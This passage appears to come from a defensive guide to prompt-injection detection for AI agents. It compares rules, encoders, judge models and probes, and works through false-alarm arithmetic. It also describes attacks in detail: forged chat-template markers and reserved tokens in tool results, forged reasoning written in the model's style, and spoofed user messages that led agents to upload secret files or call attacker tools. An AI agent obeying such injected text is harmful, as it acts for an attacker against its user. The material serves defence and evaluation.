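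Short summaries also omit details that an agent's safety depends on. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their detector has trouble distinguishing booking the cheapest hotel from booking the most expensive one. In the finance example, "email report" could mean sending the report to the manager or to an outsider. The forged ledger note would probably pass as well, because opening a ledger is related to preparing a finance report.

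### Choosing between them

The table compares the four kinds of detector.

| Detector | Cost | Context used | Resistance to rewording | Exposure to the injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Almost nothing to run, but someone must keep them up to date | The matching string | Low | Can't follow its instructions |
| Word-frequency model | Under 1 millisecond in Corll's test | Words or character runs, with little of their order | Depends on the training examples | Can't follow its instructions |
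| Small encoder | 19–92 milliseconds per 512 tokens for Prompt Guard 2 | One window of text | Better than rules, but uneven | Can't follow its instructions |
| Language model as judge | About 2–14 seconds per check for PromptSleuth | Whatever the operator supplies, such as the user's request | Potentially the highest | Could follow its instructions |

A PromptSleuth check took 1.78 seconds with GPT-4.1 mini and 13.61 seconds with GPT-5 mini, including the trip to OpenAI's servers. A trivial question took 1.54 and 5.60 seconds, respectively. If the finance assistant waited for one check on each of its twelve requests, the checks would add about 21 seconds with GPT-4.1 mini and nearly three minutes with GPT-5 mini. Asking the GPT-4.1 mini judge to explain its reasoning raised its share of missed attacks from 0% to 14.9%.

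For most agents, an encoder trained on tool results is the best starting point. Rules for known attacks add little overhead, but the operator should test each one on their own documents before using it, since a flag from either detector can interrupt the task. A word-frequency model makes sense where even a 20-millisecond delay is too long, or where the operator has enough labelled examples to train one.

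A judge is too slow for many systems to use on every passage. Corll's design saves time by sending only uncertain cases to slower detectors, but a politely worded injection with a low encoder score may never reach the judge. For the finance assistant, it would be safer to choose which passages go to the judge by their source and by what the agent can do next. The gateway could send the judge every new passage from a supplier, including those with low encoder scores, before the assistant emails the report.

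## Recognising text that pretends to come from another role

Role spoofing makes text from one source look as if it came from a more trusted one, and it can change the role or goal behind a plan. For example, the supplier's invoice might contain a passage formatted like a new message from the analyst. The model receives the passage inside a tool result, but if it treats the passage as her request, it may follow it as readily as a real one. A gateway should be well placed to catch this because each request records which text came from a tool, whereas the model receives that record only as more tokens in the same sequence.

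### How a chat template builds one stream of tokens

The software that serves a model uses a chat template, a set of formatting rules that comes with the model, to turn a list of messages into one sequence of tokens. According to *Chat templates*, documentation from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, the template adds role markers that let the model follow the conversation's structure. It can also end the sequence with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without this marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

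Markers differ between models, even between two models fine-tuned from the same base. One of Hugging Face's examples puts a pair of markers around each user message, while another names the speaker before each message. A gateway rule written for one model's markers may therefore miss another's.

In the finance assistant's third request, the invoice sits between markers that open and close a tool result. If the invoice contains its own copy of the closing marker, the text after that copy may appear to be outside the tool result. This resembles SQL injection, and part of the problem has an exact fix, which is unusual for prompt injection.

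### One reserved token or several ordinary ones

Most chat models have reserved tokens, which are vocabulary entries set aside for markers. Each has its own ID number and learned vector. A reserved token should appear only where the template puts it, but a tokeniser may also produce one from text in a message. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) explains that common tokenisers first search the text for strings in a table of added tokens, then split the rest into ordinary pieces. If that search covers the invoice, a marker written there becomes the same reserved token that the template uses; otherwise it becomes several ordinary tokens.

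*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that the twelve-character marker that opens a message in Qwen3 models can become either one reserved token or six ordinary ones. The text in the request and the logs is the same either way. Whoever runs the tokeniser decides which tokens the attacker's characters become.

Many operators haven't made that choice deliberately. Zhan and colleagues found that vLLM, a common program for serving models, passes a marker inside a tool result to the model as a reserved token. Yang and colleagues tested the tokenisers of 256 popular chat models with their default settings, and text in a user's message could produce a reserved token in every one.

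### How much the reserved token adds to an attack

Zhan and colleagues' study, from September 2026, measured how much a spoofing attack gains from reserved tokens. It used InjecAgent, a benchmark that gives an agent a user's task and a tool result containing an injection. An attack succeeded if the agent called the attacker's tool. The experimenters put a forged system message into each tool result and compared three encodings of exactly the same text:

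- **Reserved:** the forged markers become reserved tokens.
- **Split:** the forged markers become ordinary tokens.
- **Matched:** the forged markers become reserved tokens, but the experimenters also break up ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result until the total number of tokens equals that of the split version.

The matched version is a control. Splitting the markers adds 7–33 tokens, and an unusual token sequence can change a model's behaviour by itself. The gap that matters is therefore

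gap = attack success rate (matched) − attack success rate (split).

The table gives results for attacks that called a harmful tool, with 400 cases per model. The first results column is for the same injection with role labels in plain words. The last column gives the gap in a second set of 400 cases, where the attacker tried to steal data.

| Model | Plain labels | Reserved | Matched | Split | Gap, harmful tool | Gap, data theft |
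|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20% | 85% | 83% | 75% | 8 points | Under 1 point |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 98% | 98% | 40% | 58 points | 50 points |
| GLM-4.5 | 0% | 72% | 71% | 11% | 60 points | 66 points |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 31% | 85% | 85% | 26% | 59 points | 39 points |

The extra tokens made almost no difference, since the matched and reserved rates never differed by more than 1.7 points. Removing the reserved tokens lowered attack success by 39–66 points on three of the four model families. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS, a forged marker in ordinary tokens was even less effective than a plain label.

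Qwen3-8B was the exception, with a gap of only 8 points. It seems to have inferred from the text alone that a new message had begun. When the experimenters turned off its reasoning, the success rate for split markers fell from 75% to 36% and the gap grew to 50 points.

The gap also appeared when agents carried out complete tasks in AgentDojo, at 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for the larger Qwen3-32B. Attacks succeeded less often on AgentDojo than on InjecAgent, even with reserved tokens. On banking tasks with Llama-3.1, attacks succeeded 22.5% of the time with reserved tokens and 6.7% without them.

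In an earlier test by Deng and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, splitting the markers lowered the probability of the attacker's tool call only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues got nearly the same result when they measured that probability on their own cases. Yet the same splitting reduced the share of successful attacks by 54 percentage points. The probability was so close to 100% that it could hardly register a change, which is a good reason to count completed attacks when testing a defence.

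Zhan and colleagues suggest that a single token can matter so much because reserved markers appear in training only at genuine boundaries between messages, so the token's vector becomes a signal that a new instruction may follow. In support, they found that the instruction-tuned model responded more strongly to reserved markers than its base model in all three pairs they compared. They also replaced only the vector at each forged marker. On Llama-3.1, the vector of the most similar ordinary token restored the attack in full, to 98%. The signal therefore comes from the vector and not the token's ID, so an attacker may still be able to use ordinary text to similar effect when reserved tokens are blocked. On Qwen3-8B, the same replacement didn't restore the attack.

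### The tokeniser option that misses tool markers

The usual advice is to turn on a tokeniser option that splits special tokens into ordinary ones. Hugging Face leaves it off by default. This option helps, but it applies only to tokens that a model's configuration lists as special, and many configurations don't list the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning.

Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which share 67 distinct tokeniser configurations. In 33 of these configurations, used by 255 of the models, the option left tool or reasoning markers intact. Yang and colleagues found in a separate audit that, with the option on, text in a message could still produce a reserved token in 56.6% of the 256 tokenisers.

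An indirect injection would most naturally imitate these markers, because the invoice reaches the model as a tool result. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, reserved tokens still raised success rates by 9–20 points when attacks used only the uncovered markers. Those success rates were 18–51 points lower than with a forged system message.

Both groups propose that the serving software encode trusted and untrusted text separately and, for the untrusted text, use a copy of the tokeniser without the table of added tokens. The invoice then cannot produce a reserved token, whatever it contains, and none of its characters change. When Zhan and colleagues applied this to 562 harmless tool results from two benchmarks, every result produced the same tokens as before.

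This guarantees which tokens the model receives, but not how it will respond to them. Yang and colleagues tested five open models with a forged user message, using a system prompt that described the task but didn't warn about injections. The attack succeeded in 99.9% of cases with normal tokenisation and 92.8% with the safer kind. The same instruction without any markers succeeded in 62.4%, so most of the forgery's advantage came from text that looked like a message boundary. With a forged system message, the safer tokenisation raised the success rate from 46.9% to 68.0%, possibly because the forged text now remained inside the user's message, where requests normally appear.

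### When text only has to sound like the right speaker

Spoofing can work without any markers. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (March 2026), Ye and colleagues argue that models identify a speaker largely by style. They use "role confusion" for the resulting error of attributing text to a source it only resembles.

The main test used forged reasoning. Many models reason in text before they answer, and they generally act on the conclusions. An attacker can put text written in the same style in a user's message or a web page. In one experiment, an agent with access to a file of secrets had to summarise a web page. A fake user command in the page led most models to upload the file in 0–2% of attempts, although one small model did so in 26%. Adding forged reasoning that justified the command raised the rate to 56–70% for every model tested.

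To test whether style was responsible, Ye and colleagues had another model rephrase the forged reasoning in a set of chat attacks. The rewritten versions made the same argument without the target model's typical vocabulary and sentence structure, and attack success fell from 61% to 10%. The quality of the argument made little difference, since absurd justifications worked in 60% of cases and plausible ones in 63%.

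This is strong evidence that style affects how models treat text, at least for reasoning. It is weaker evidence about text that imitates a user, since the fake user command mostly failed when used alone. Users also have no single style that an attacker could copy or an experimenter could remove.

### The October 2026 tests on frontier models

In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with attacks that imitate both the structure and the content of a user's message. The forged role markers in these attacks always reached the model as ordinary tokens.

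The experimenters also measured how often each model carried out a task when the real user asked for it, and how often it did so when the request came from a forged user message in a tool result. They needed both measurements because a model might refuse a harmful request from anyone, including its user, so a refusal alone doesn't show that it identified the speaker correctly. They used more than 100 random pairs of tasks per model from AgentDojo's office suite, which includes email and calendar work.

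| Model | Real user's request followed | Injected request followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

Each ratio compares how often a model followed injected requests with how often it followed real ones, so it is not an attack success rate. Claude Opus 5 has a high ratio, 104%, because it followed 29.7% of the injected requests and about as few of the real ones. The difference from 100% is within the margin of error, so the model probably doesn't follow injected requests more often than real ones.

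These tests let the attacker put any characters into the tool result. AgentDojo normally converts tool results to YAML, a format that escapes some characters by replacing them with harmless codes. With YAML, GPT-5.4's ratio was 87%, but the attack didn't work on Claude Opus 5. When the experimenters switched the format to JSON and escaped quotation marks and line breaks, the ratios were 83% for GPT-5.4 and 84% for Opus 5. Ordinary escaping can therefore stop a particular attack on a particular model, but it isn't a reliable defence in general.

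Edelman and colleagues then separated the two kinds of cue by asking models who had sent a passage. Some conversations had misleading content but no forged markers, while others had forged markers but used random web text that suited no speaker. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong when the content was misleading but often wrong when the markers were forged, while GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content. The exact results depended on the wording of the question, but they suggest that style is only one of the cues models use, and that its importance varies more than Ye and colleagues' account implies.

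Training Qwen3.5-27B to resist one cue did little to help it resist the other. After fine-tuning on misleading content, the model correctly identified the text's source in every new test of that kind, but it was wrong every time the text imitated Qwen's own markers. A second version, fine-tuned on forged markers, had the opposite results.

Edelman and colleagues offer an explanation for why models accept forged role markers. A model could learn to identify roles from reserved tokens alone, and they prove that a two-layer transformer is enough to do this. But ordinary training conversations contain no forged markers, so a model that also accepts imitations gives the same answers, and training does not correct it.

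### Whether an attacker needs reserved tokens

Zhan and colleagues found that removing reserved tokens prevented most attacks on three model families, but Edelman and colleagues found that attacks without these tokens could work on every model they tried. The two groups measured different things, so their results conflict less than they first appear to.

Zhan and colleagues kept the text the same and changed only the tokens, which shows how much reserved tokens add to a given attack. Edelman and colleagues never allowed reserved tokens, so their results show that an attack can succeed without these tokens but not how much stronger the tokens would make it. Edelman and colleagues used more elaborate attacks that imitated a longer exchange and the way a user would phrase a request. Zhan and colleagues used one fixed forged block for each model family. The September study used open models that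 an operator can run, while most of the October results come from commercial models.

The September study suggests that attackers don't need reserved tokens. When its experimenters searched for other spellings of the markers, the best ones brought attack success to within 2–12 points of the undefended rate. An operator who controls the tokeniser should still block reserved tokens in untrusted text, since this takes almost no effort and defeats the simplest forgeries on many models, but it doesn't fully prevent role spoofing.

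### What a gateway can do about false roles

A gateway helps most by preserving the source of each passage. Some applications make this impossible by filling in a template and sending the result as one long user message, so the gateway receives the operator's rules, the analyst's request and the invoice under a single role. If the application sends each as a separate message, the gateway can compare the role claimed in a passage with the role of the message that contains it.

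Such a comparison could look for the model's own markers, other models' markers, and plain statements that the following text comes from the user or the operator. These statements deserve attention. Ye and colleagues wrote 212 ways of introducing the same command in a web page, and 24% of them stated that the command came from the user. The 5% of versions that the model represented most strongly as user text all included such a statement.

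A role claim inside a tool result is suspicious, but not proof of an attack. Meeting minutes and exported chats name their speakers, and technical documents quote role markers. In the finance assistant's case, the gateway would be justified in blocking a passage of an invoice that contains a copy of the model's own marker, since a supplier has no ordinary reason to include it. A line that names the analyst as its author is weaker evidence, so the gateway could let the assistant continue drafting but hold the email until she confirms that she wrote the line. As with other patterns, the gateway should check both the original and the normalised text.

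It can also escape or remove markers before the request reaches the model, but general-purpose escaping may miss them. Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, tested Handlebars, a tool for filling in templates. By default, it escapes characters with a special meaning in web pages, such as angle brackets. This changed every marker in three of the six marker styles tested but none in two others, which use headings or a role name followed by a colon. In attacks on GPT-4o mini, escaping lowered the success rate from 56% to 12% for one of the covered styles, but the rate for role names with colons stayed at 100%. Escaping rules therefore have to match the markers that the model responds to.

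Even accurate rules have mixed effects. Yang and colleagues compared the safer tokenisation with three ways of altering markers. The system prompt told each model to treat the user's message as data. The table gives the success rate of a forged user message placed inside the real one.

| Model | No defence | Markers deleted | Placeholder instead | Look-alike characters | Safer tokenisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
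| Gemma-4-31B | 8% | 1% | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 45% | 24% | 54% | 50% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 99% | 1% | 6% | 27% | 23% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46% | 67% | 59% | 52% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Deleting markers almost eliminated the attack on Ministral but made it more successful on Qwen3.8. Nothing helped GPT-OSS, which followed the instruction 99% of the time even without markers. An operator therefore has to test any such rule on the model that will receive the text, and test it again after changing models.

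Altering markers also damages documents that legitimately contain them. Yang and colleagues asked the models to copy, count or redact markers in a block of text. Accuracy averaged 2% when the gateway deleted the markers, 23–24% with placeholders or look-alikes, and 60% with the safer tokenisation. This loss of accuracy hardly matters for a finance assistant, but it would matter for a coding agent working on a chat application. None of the methods noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks.

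### What the gateway cannot tell from the text

When an outside provider runs the model, the gateway sends text and the provider's tokeniser converts it to tokens, so the gateway cannot detect whether a marker in the invoice became a reserved token. Zhan and colleagues note that some hosted services reject text containing reserved markers, and limit their conclusions to models that operators run themselves. A customer can ask the provider how it encodes tool results, but cannot check the answer by inspecting the request.

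An operator who hosts the model can check directly by putting a written-out marker in a harmless tool result and inspecting the token IDs that reach the model. The test should include tool markers, because the standard option would pass a test with only user and system markers. The fix also belongs in the serving software, because a gateway that forwards text doesn't control how that text is tokenised.

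Recognising a false role by its style is harder, even for an operator who controls the whole system. Many harmless documents sound like a user's request, as the departmental summary does when it asks for corrections, so flagging that style would interrupt legitimate work. Models also rely on different cues, and the gateway has no information about which ones affect a particular model.

Ye and colleagues' rewriting experiment suggests that paraphrasing untrusted text before the model reads it might also work as a defence. They used rewriting to identify the cause of the attack and didn't test it as a defence. Paraphrasing would add a model call for every document and could change the figures in a ledger.

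### Probes that read the model's view of who is speaking

The gateway knows the true source of a passage but not how the model will interpret it. A linear probe can supply the missing half. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a vector for every token. A probe is a small classifier that takes such a vector, *h*, and estimates which role the model has associated with the token:

P(role r) = e^(wᵣ·h + bᵣ) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all roles)

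Training the probe sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* for each role and leaves the model unchanged. If the probe gives part of the invoice a high probability of being user text, the model is probably treating that part as if it came from the user.

Ye and colleagues trained their probe on neutral web text, wrapping each passage in the markers for every role in turn. The words were the same for all roles, so the probe could learn only how the markers changed the model's vectors. A probe trained on real conversations might instead learn that questions come from users and tables come from tools, which would reveal little about the model.

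They then applied the probes to real conversations with four open models. When they wrapped users' messages in tool markers, the probes still gave the messages a 76–88% average probability of being user text, and never more than 20% of being tool text. The scores also predicted whether attacks would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a file, they kept the command the same and varied only its introduction. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

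Edelman and colleagues built a detector from this idea. They first asked the model who had sent each passage. In a test on two models, this identified every injection and raised no false alarms. When the attacker added a sentence telling the model how to answer, detection fell to 0% for Gemma 4 31B and 25% for Qwen3.5-27B. The probes still detected every injection, because they don't depend on the model's answer.

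Unlike Ye and colleagues, they trained their probes on whole artificial conversations filled with random tokens. The detector uses the highest score of any token in a tool result. On both models, it could detect more than 99% of successful spoofing attacks without flagging any of 2,156 harmless runs. It also did better than probes trained on examples of actual injections.

These figures come from favourable conditions. The test included only role-spoofing attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs, and most of the harmless runs came from the researchers' own set of simple tasks.

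Results were weaker on a broader set of attacks. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five detectors that use a model's internal signals, using 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless inputs for each of two open models. One detector was a version of Ye and colleagues' probes that measures how much a passage resembles system text. Its AUROC was 0.71 on Qwen3.6 and 0.77 on Gemma 4. AUROC is the probability that a random injection scores higher than a random harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

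It did better on attacks that succeeded, with scores of 0.82 and 0.80, as one would expect if successful attacks more often confuse the model about roles. A detector that tracks whether the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction scored higher still on these attacks, at 0.95 and 0.89. Gupta and Tembey adapted each method to a common format, so their figures don't show how well Edelman and colleagues' newer probes would do on the same attacks.

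Probes need access to the model's internal vectors, which a text-only interface doesn't provide. An operator who runs an open model can calculate the scores while the model reads the prompt and send them to the gateway before the agent calls a tool. The probes have to be trained for that model. Customers of a hosted model depend on the provider to run probes, and some providers do. Edelman and colleagues cite Anthropic's description of linear probes that flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5. A gateway could run a probe on a separate open model, but this would measure how that model interprets the invoice, and the assistant's model might respond to different cues.

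A role probe also can't detect an injection that doesn't imitate another role. If the forged note about the current ledger reads like an ordinary document, the model can correctly recognise it as tool output and still open the wrong file.

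## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

A classifier with good benchmark scores can still raise too many false alarms in use, because nearly everything it reads is harmless. The number depends on its false-positive rate at the chosen threshold, how rare attacks are and how often the gateway checks each task.

### False alarms in a million requests

Suppose a gateway handles 1,000,000 requests, 1,000 of them contain an injection, and the classifier has a recall of 95%. These figures are assumptions, not measurements of real traffic. Precision is then

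precision = injections flagged ÷ (injections flagged + benign requests flagged).

| False-positive rate | Injections flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24% | 950 | about 12,400 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 950 | about 1,000 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 950 | about 100 | 90% |

If a person spent two minutes on each flag, reviewing them all would take about 445 hours at the highest rate and 65 hours at 0.1%. At the highest rate, the reviewer would find 13 false alarms for every real attack.

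For the same detector, precision also changes with the share of inputs that are attacks. Shire and Kim calculated that the precision of their best detector would fall from 43% to 7% if attacks went from one input in 100 to one in 1,000. Few operators know what share of their own inputs are attacks. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) assume that 1% of tool results carry an attack, which they say is close to an estimate for CVs but higher than estimates for web pages.

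### How false alarms add up over a task

An agent's task gives the classifier many chances to make a mistake. If the gateway makes *n* independent checks on a harmless task, each with a false-positive rate *f*, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With 20 checks and a 1.24% false alarm rate per check, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task is 1 − 0.9876²⁰, or about 22%. If every flag stops the agent, more than a fifth of harmless tasks fail. The formula also applies to the windows of a long document. A contract of about 30,000 tokens fills 60 windows of 512 tokens, and with a false alarm rate of 0.5% per window, the classifier would flag 26% of harmless contracts of that length (1 − 0.995⁶⁰).

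Both results assume that false alarms on different checks are independent. Dependence between checks doesn't change the average number of false alarms, which is 0.25 per task in the first example, but it changes how many tasks they affect. If false alarms always came 20 to a task, 1.24% of tasks would stop, compared with 24.8% if no task had more than one.

Real errors tend to cluster, because files from one supplier share a layout and neighbouring windows share a subject. Fewer tasks fail than if errors were independent, but the same people have trouble every time. If the classifier flags one supplier's invoice format, the finance analyst may never get a report that includes that supplier. Clustering is most extreme when the classifier rescores identical text. If it always gives the same text the same score, it makes no new mistakes when the agent resends its history, so the twelve requests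 for one report are not twelve independent checks.

Liu measured this effect by replaying the correct tool calls for 97 AgentDojo tasks, with no attacks, and counting a task as blocked if a detector flagged any of its tool results. These three detectors had similar false-positive rates:

| Detector | Harmless tool results flagged | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% |
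| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% |

The tasks had 3.5 tool results on average. If every task were the same length and false alarms were independent, 70–74% of tasks would be blocked. ProtectAI v2 blocked close to that share. Prompt Guard 1 flagged slightly more results but blocked far fewer tasks, so its false alarms were probably concentrated in fewer tasks. An operator therefore needs to count blocked tasks as well as flagged results.

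### What PIDS-Bench tested

Shire and Kim's PIDS-Bench, from September 2026, measures how often detectors flag harmless text that resembles an attack. Its main collection has 35,000 prompts, slightly more than half of them injections. The injections come from three public datasets, plus paraphrases generated for two rarer types of attack. Most of the benign prompts come from four public collections of instructions and conversations, and Shire and Kim used GPT-4o mini to reword them. They kept all versions of a prompt in the same part of the data so that a detector couldn't do well in the test by recognising a paraphrase of a prompt it had been trained on.

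They trained three detectors of their own: a word-frequency model and two encoders, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. They also tested two public injection detectors, ProtectAI v2 and DeBERTa-PI, and two models they treat as general safety classifiers, Prompt Guard 2 86M and Llama Guard 3-1B. Their small rule set served as a baseline. Besides the ordinary test, there were five stress sets:

| Stress set | Size | Contents |
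|---|---|---|
| Hard benign | 1,472 | Harmless prompts about security, system prompts or model behaviour |
| Obfuscated | 405 | Injections with disguised characters |
| Balanced types | 2,297 | Six types of attack in similar numbers, plus benign prompts |
| New subjects | 2,000 | Medical, legal, financial and programming text, half of it injections |
| New formats | 1,998 | Prompts wrapped in JSON, surrounded by padding or given an official-sounding opening, half of them injections |

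The hard benign prompts include 872 from public collections and 600 written for the benchmark. Two people independently checked a sample of 200 and agreed in 199 cases on whether the prompt was benign, so mislabelled attacks can't explain many of the false alarms reported below.

The benchmark's main score on the ordinary test is F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

F1 reaches 1 only if a detector flags every injection and nothing else. Because precision depends on how common attacks are, F1 does too. A detector with 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 1.24% has an F1 of 0.97 when half the inputs are attacks, but only 0.13 on the assumed million requests.

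The table shows results at each detector's default setting or a threshold of 0.5. The last three columns give the share of benign prompts flagged.

| Detector | F1, ordinary test | Hard benign, public sources | Hard benign, written for the test | New formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency model | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% | 79.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% | 78.3% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
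| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% | 45.2% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% | 22.2% |

DeBERTa had the best F1 and flagged only 1.24% of ordinary benign prompts, but flagged 31% of security-related benign prompts from public sources. The two general safety classifiers flagged fewer hard benign prompts than the in-house detectors did, but missed more than half of the injections in the ordinary test.

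The rule set had a recall of only 0.035 and raised no false alarms on the ordinary test, but it flagged 23% of the hard benign prompts. The rules were not learned from training data, so at least part of the false-alarm problem comes from words that attacks share with honest discussion of security.

The benchmark deliberately collects difficult prompts, so these stress rates don't predict how often a detector will be wrong in normal use. An operator who knows how much of their traffic resembles these prompts can still make a rough estimate. If 2% of requests resembled the public hard benign prompts and the rest resembled the ordinary ones, DeBERTa's overall false-positive rate would be 0.98 × 1.24% + 0.02 × 31.4%, or about 1.8%. For a security help desk where half the requests resembled the hard prompts, it would be about 16%.

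### Why a different threshold did not solve it

Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1 on their own three detectors. They wanted an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the public hard benign prompts. No threshold met both targets for any detector in any of its five training runs. With F1 at 0.95 or higher, the lowest average false-positive rates were 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for the word-frequency model and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

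Raising the threshold removes only the false alarms that score between the old threshold and the new one. In the training run that Shire and Kim examined, DeBERTa gave 32% of the hard benign prompts a score of at least 0.9 and 63% a score of 0.1 or less, with few in between. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would therefore remove few false alarms.

Shire and Kim retrained the encoders with 419 extra harmless examples that used security language, which reduced false alarms much more on the prompts written for the test than on the public ones. DeBERTa's false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the prompts written for the test, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public ones. DistilBERT's fell from 48.4% to 1.2% on the first set and from 46.1% to 39.0% on the second. The extra examples resembled the prompts written for the test, so the encoders may have learned to recognise that style.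 They might do better on the public prompts if trained on similar examples, which the study didn't try. A vendor's claim to have fixed over-blocking on one test set is therefore weak evidence about an operator's own documents.

### Harmless text that uses the words of an attack

The security-related terms that the word-frequency model weighted most heavily towards "injection" included "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system". About 39% of the public hard benign prompts mention a system, a tool or context, and 23% contain a term associated with overriding instructions. One user asked for help writing a system prompt that would resist attempts to change the assistant's role, and the model gave the request a score of 0.85.

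Shire and Kim suspect that the encoders rely on similar cues, though they didn't test this directly. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) supports this. It identifies three shortcuts in defences against injection: the position of a piece of text, particular trigger words and the topic. It also reports similar effects in separate prompt classifiers trained mostly on attacks.

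A classifier can raise more false alarms when harmless prompts contain more trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested safety classifiers on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words common in injections. The Granite classifier flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three, while LLaDA-Guard flagged none. Each group had only about 113 prompts, so small differences are unreliable.

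False alarms also affect documents an agent retrieves. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that its combined defences flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved passages, mostly text that reads like instructions, such as technical documentation about system commands. In *BrowseSafe++*, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false-positive rate of the frontier models asked to detect injections, but it still flagged 3.8–4.8% of benign web pages.

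The finance assistant's subject matter may be less of a problem. In PIDS-Bench, DistilBERT and the word-frequency model each flagged about 1% of benign financial text and about 25% of benign legal text, although DistilBERT's rate on legal text varied widely between training runs. An operator who added contracts to the assistant's document store might therefore see a sudden rise in false alarms.

### Why JSON and tool output raise false alarms

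In PIDS-Bench, DeBERTa flagged 38% of the hard benign prompts in their original format. Wrapping prompts from this set in JSON, a common format for tool results, raised the rate to 72%. Padding them raised it to 80%, and an official-sounding opening raised it to 92%. The test shows that JSON increases false alarms on difficult text, but it didn't measure the effect on ordinary text such as an invoice.

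Liu reports that ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30% of harmless tool results on AgentDojo and 67% on τ-bench. Liu also reports that PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to a tool result that contained only a notice that a password had been updated.

The likely cause is a mismatch with the training data. The benign examples in PIDS-Bench are mostly instructions and chat messages, while about 10% of its injections place hostile text in the arguments of a tool call or the fields of a tool's response. A detector trained on such data could learn to associate field names and brackets with attacks, because they rarely appear in the harmless examples.

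Liu tested part of this explanation by removing the YAML field names from tool results. PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its recall stayed at 73–74%. Cleaning up the format is therefore an easy way to reduce false alarms at the default threshold, but it did much less to help PIGuard tell injections from harmless results. When Liu set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless results, PIGuard still caught only 3% of injections.

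False alarms matter more for agents than for chatbots, since most of what an agent reads after its first request comes from tools, and one flag can end the task. A low false-positive rate on emails and web pages is weak evidence of how a detector will treat tool results. The two agent benchmarks gave fairly similar results for which detectors over-blocked, although they differ in format and subject. An operator can therefore learn a lot from testing a detector on a modest sample of real tool output.

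### Recall when false alarms must be rare

If false alarms have to be rare, the useful measure is recall at a fixed, low false-positive rate. Akinrele and Gowda reported this measure in May 2026 for detectors trained on 694 prompts. They repeated the training with three different samples of the data and tested every detector under four conditions. The table gives average results for their DeBERTa model and for LLM Guard, an open-source security toolkit that uses ProtectAI v2.

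| Test | DeBERTa, 1% false positives | DeBERTa, 5% | DeBERTa, 10% | LLM Guard, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the training sources | 74% | 94% | 97% | 27% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 34% | 52% | 59% | 21% |
| Injections and harmless prompts with attack words | 35% | 60% | 64% | 0.3% |
| A standard injection benchmark | 10% | 29% | 45% | 33% |

DeBERTa did very well on data like its own training set and much worse elsewhere. The attacks in the second test are requests for harmful content, so it doesn't really test injection detection. The third test uses NotInject for its benign prompts, and LLM Guard almost completely failed on it, catching no injections at a 1% false-positive rate. Yet LLM Guard beat DeBERTa on the standard benchmark at a 5% false-positive rate, so an operator who read only that result would misjudge both detectors.

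Which detector catches more injections can also depend on the threshold. On the third test, at a 1% false positive rate, a word-frequency model caught 23% of injections and DeBERTa caught 35%. At a 10% false positive rate, the word-frequency model caught 75% and DeBERTa 64%. These are averages over three training samples, and DeBERTa's results varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points at a 5% false positive rate.

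Akinrele and Gowda suggest that poor calibration explains much of the weakness at strict thresholds. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the inputs it scores at 0.9 are attacks. Calibration matters for interpreting a score, but the usual corrections can't improve the recall figures in the table. They change the scores without changing the order of the inputs, and recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on that order. When Shire and Kim tried one such correction on their encoders, it roughly halved the calibration error but left the false-positive rate on hard benign prompts unchanged.

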